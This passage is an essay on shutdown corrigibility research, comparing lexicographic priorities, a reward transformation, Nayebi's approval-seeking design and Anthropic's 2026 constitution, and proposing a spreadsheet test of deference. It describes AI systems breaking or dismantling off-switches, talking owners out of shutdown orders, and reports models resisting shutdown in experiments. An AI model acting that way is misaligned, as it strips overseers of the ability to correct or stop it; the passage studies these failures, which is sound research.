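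Absolute priorities can also make an AI behave oddly when it can't be sure of the result of its actions. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an AI with an absolute rule against killing could never drive a car, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They consider shutdown easier, because the command is clear and designers can prepare a safe way to stop. But Soares and colleagues warned that an AI that gives obedience absolute priority could still check its shutdown mechanism endlessly.

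They leave open how to implement the ordering. If the training data omitted the person's command, the AI would learn only whether people usually prefer it on or off. They therefore think it more sensible to build the priority in than to have the AI learn it. An error in a built-in priority would be serious, because nothing lower in the ordering could outweigh it. If the AI failed to recognise some commands as shutdown commands, it would have no reason to obey them.

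### Whether strict corrigibility goes against the grain

MIRI's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains such failures by arguing that a capable AI is useful because it finds ways around obstacles to its goal, and an instruction to stop is an obstacle to most goals. Strict corrigibility therefore requires an exception to a skill that works everywhere else. The gaps in the three designs fit this explanation. The transformed robot dismantles the switch because its parts are useful, Nayebi's AI breaks the switch so that it can defer for longer, and an AI with a lexicographic ordering talks its owner out of giving the order. Each design's formal objective permits what the AI does.

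Hudson's transformation is the best reply, because it doesn't put obedience in conflict with the AI's problem-solving. The AI can already refuse updates without penalty, so a more capable AI gains nothing by looking for a cleverer way to prevent them. The remaining danger comes from plans that disable the switch for some other reason. How often a very capable AI would find such a plan is an empirical question that small simulated worlds can't answer.

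MIRI's argument also applies before an AI has any of these objectives. A proof about an agent that maximises a certain function doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Nayebi says his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Hudson argues that even a system that doesn't neatly maximise anything would probably become more corrigible with the transformed rewards, since training would always reward accepting an update more than refusing it. This is plausible for situations that come up in training, but it gives less reason to expect the system to accept correction when it has an opportunity to resist that it has never had before.

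Adam Gleave doubts that strict corrigibility is attainable or desirable. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, he and Freedman use examples from assistance games to warn generally that a formal guarantee can disappear after small and reasonable changes to its assumptions. The warning applies equally to a theorem that needs a discount factor below 0.1. They also argue that safety researchers should care whether a design leads to catastrophe, not whether it has a particular abstract property.

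Nayebi's design gives Gleave some support on desirability, because it asks for approval before every action, like the household robot in Gleave and Freedman's example. The transformation avoids this problem, because its AI can act without asking and still accept an order to stop. Another objection applies to both. An AI that accepts every authorised correction also accepts bad ones, and Hudson warns that people could use the update channel to turn an AI from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves a few private interests. An AI that judged corrections for itself might refuse bad ones, but it might also refuse good ones, so whether to build one depends on whether its judgement is more trustworthy than the people and rules that control the channel.

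### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and priorities it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic does not want Claude's support for human oversight to depend on Claude doubting its own judgement. It asks Claude not to resist oversight even if Claude is confident, and perhaps correct, that resisting would be right.

The reason it gives is that people can't yet check an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to tell justified resistance from unjustified resistance. They have less evidence than Claude does, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they have. Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes mean losing something good. The insurance assistant faced the same trade-off when it gave up an expected 7.5 by stopping, because nobody could tell from the outside whether its 99% confidence was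 justified.

Under the constitution, Claude may argue, and it may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown and retraining. In the household case, it could refuse to help the owner defraud her insurer, but it would have to stop cancelling her policy when she told it to. The constitution also expresses the hope that Claude will support oversight because it shares the concern behind it. It prioritises safety in case training fails to give Claude good values. But the same training has to instil that priority, so one failure could damage both.

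Observers could test whether a model has this kind of commitment by comparing how it responds to corrections it agrees with and corrections it thinks are wrong. Neither Hudson's language-model experiment nor the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues includes this comparison. But Schlatter and colleagues did report a related finding, cited by Benavoli and colleagues, that most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. System prompts are supposed to take precedence, so these models did not treat the developer's shutdown instruction as an overriding priority.

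Researchers could test this directly by asking a model to fill in a spreadsheet and then telling it to replace some of its answers. Some replacements would fix mistakes, and others would introduce errors that the model could easily detect. The wording and authority of the instruction would be the same in both cases. A model that defers only because it is uncertain should accept fewer corrections as it becomes more confident in its answers. A strictly corrigible model could object to the bad corrections, but it should not undo or work around them.
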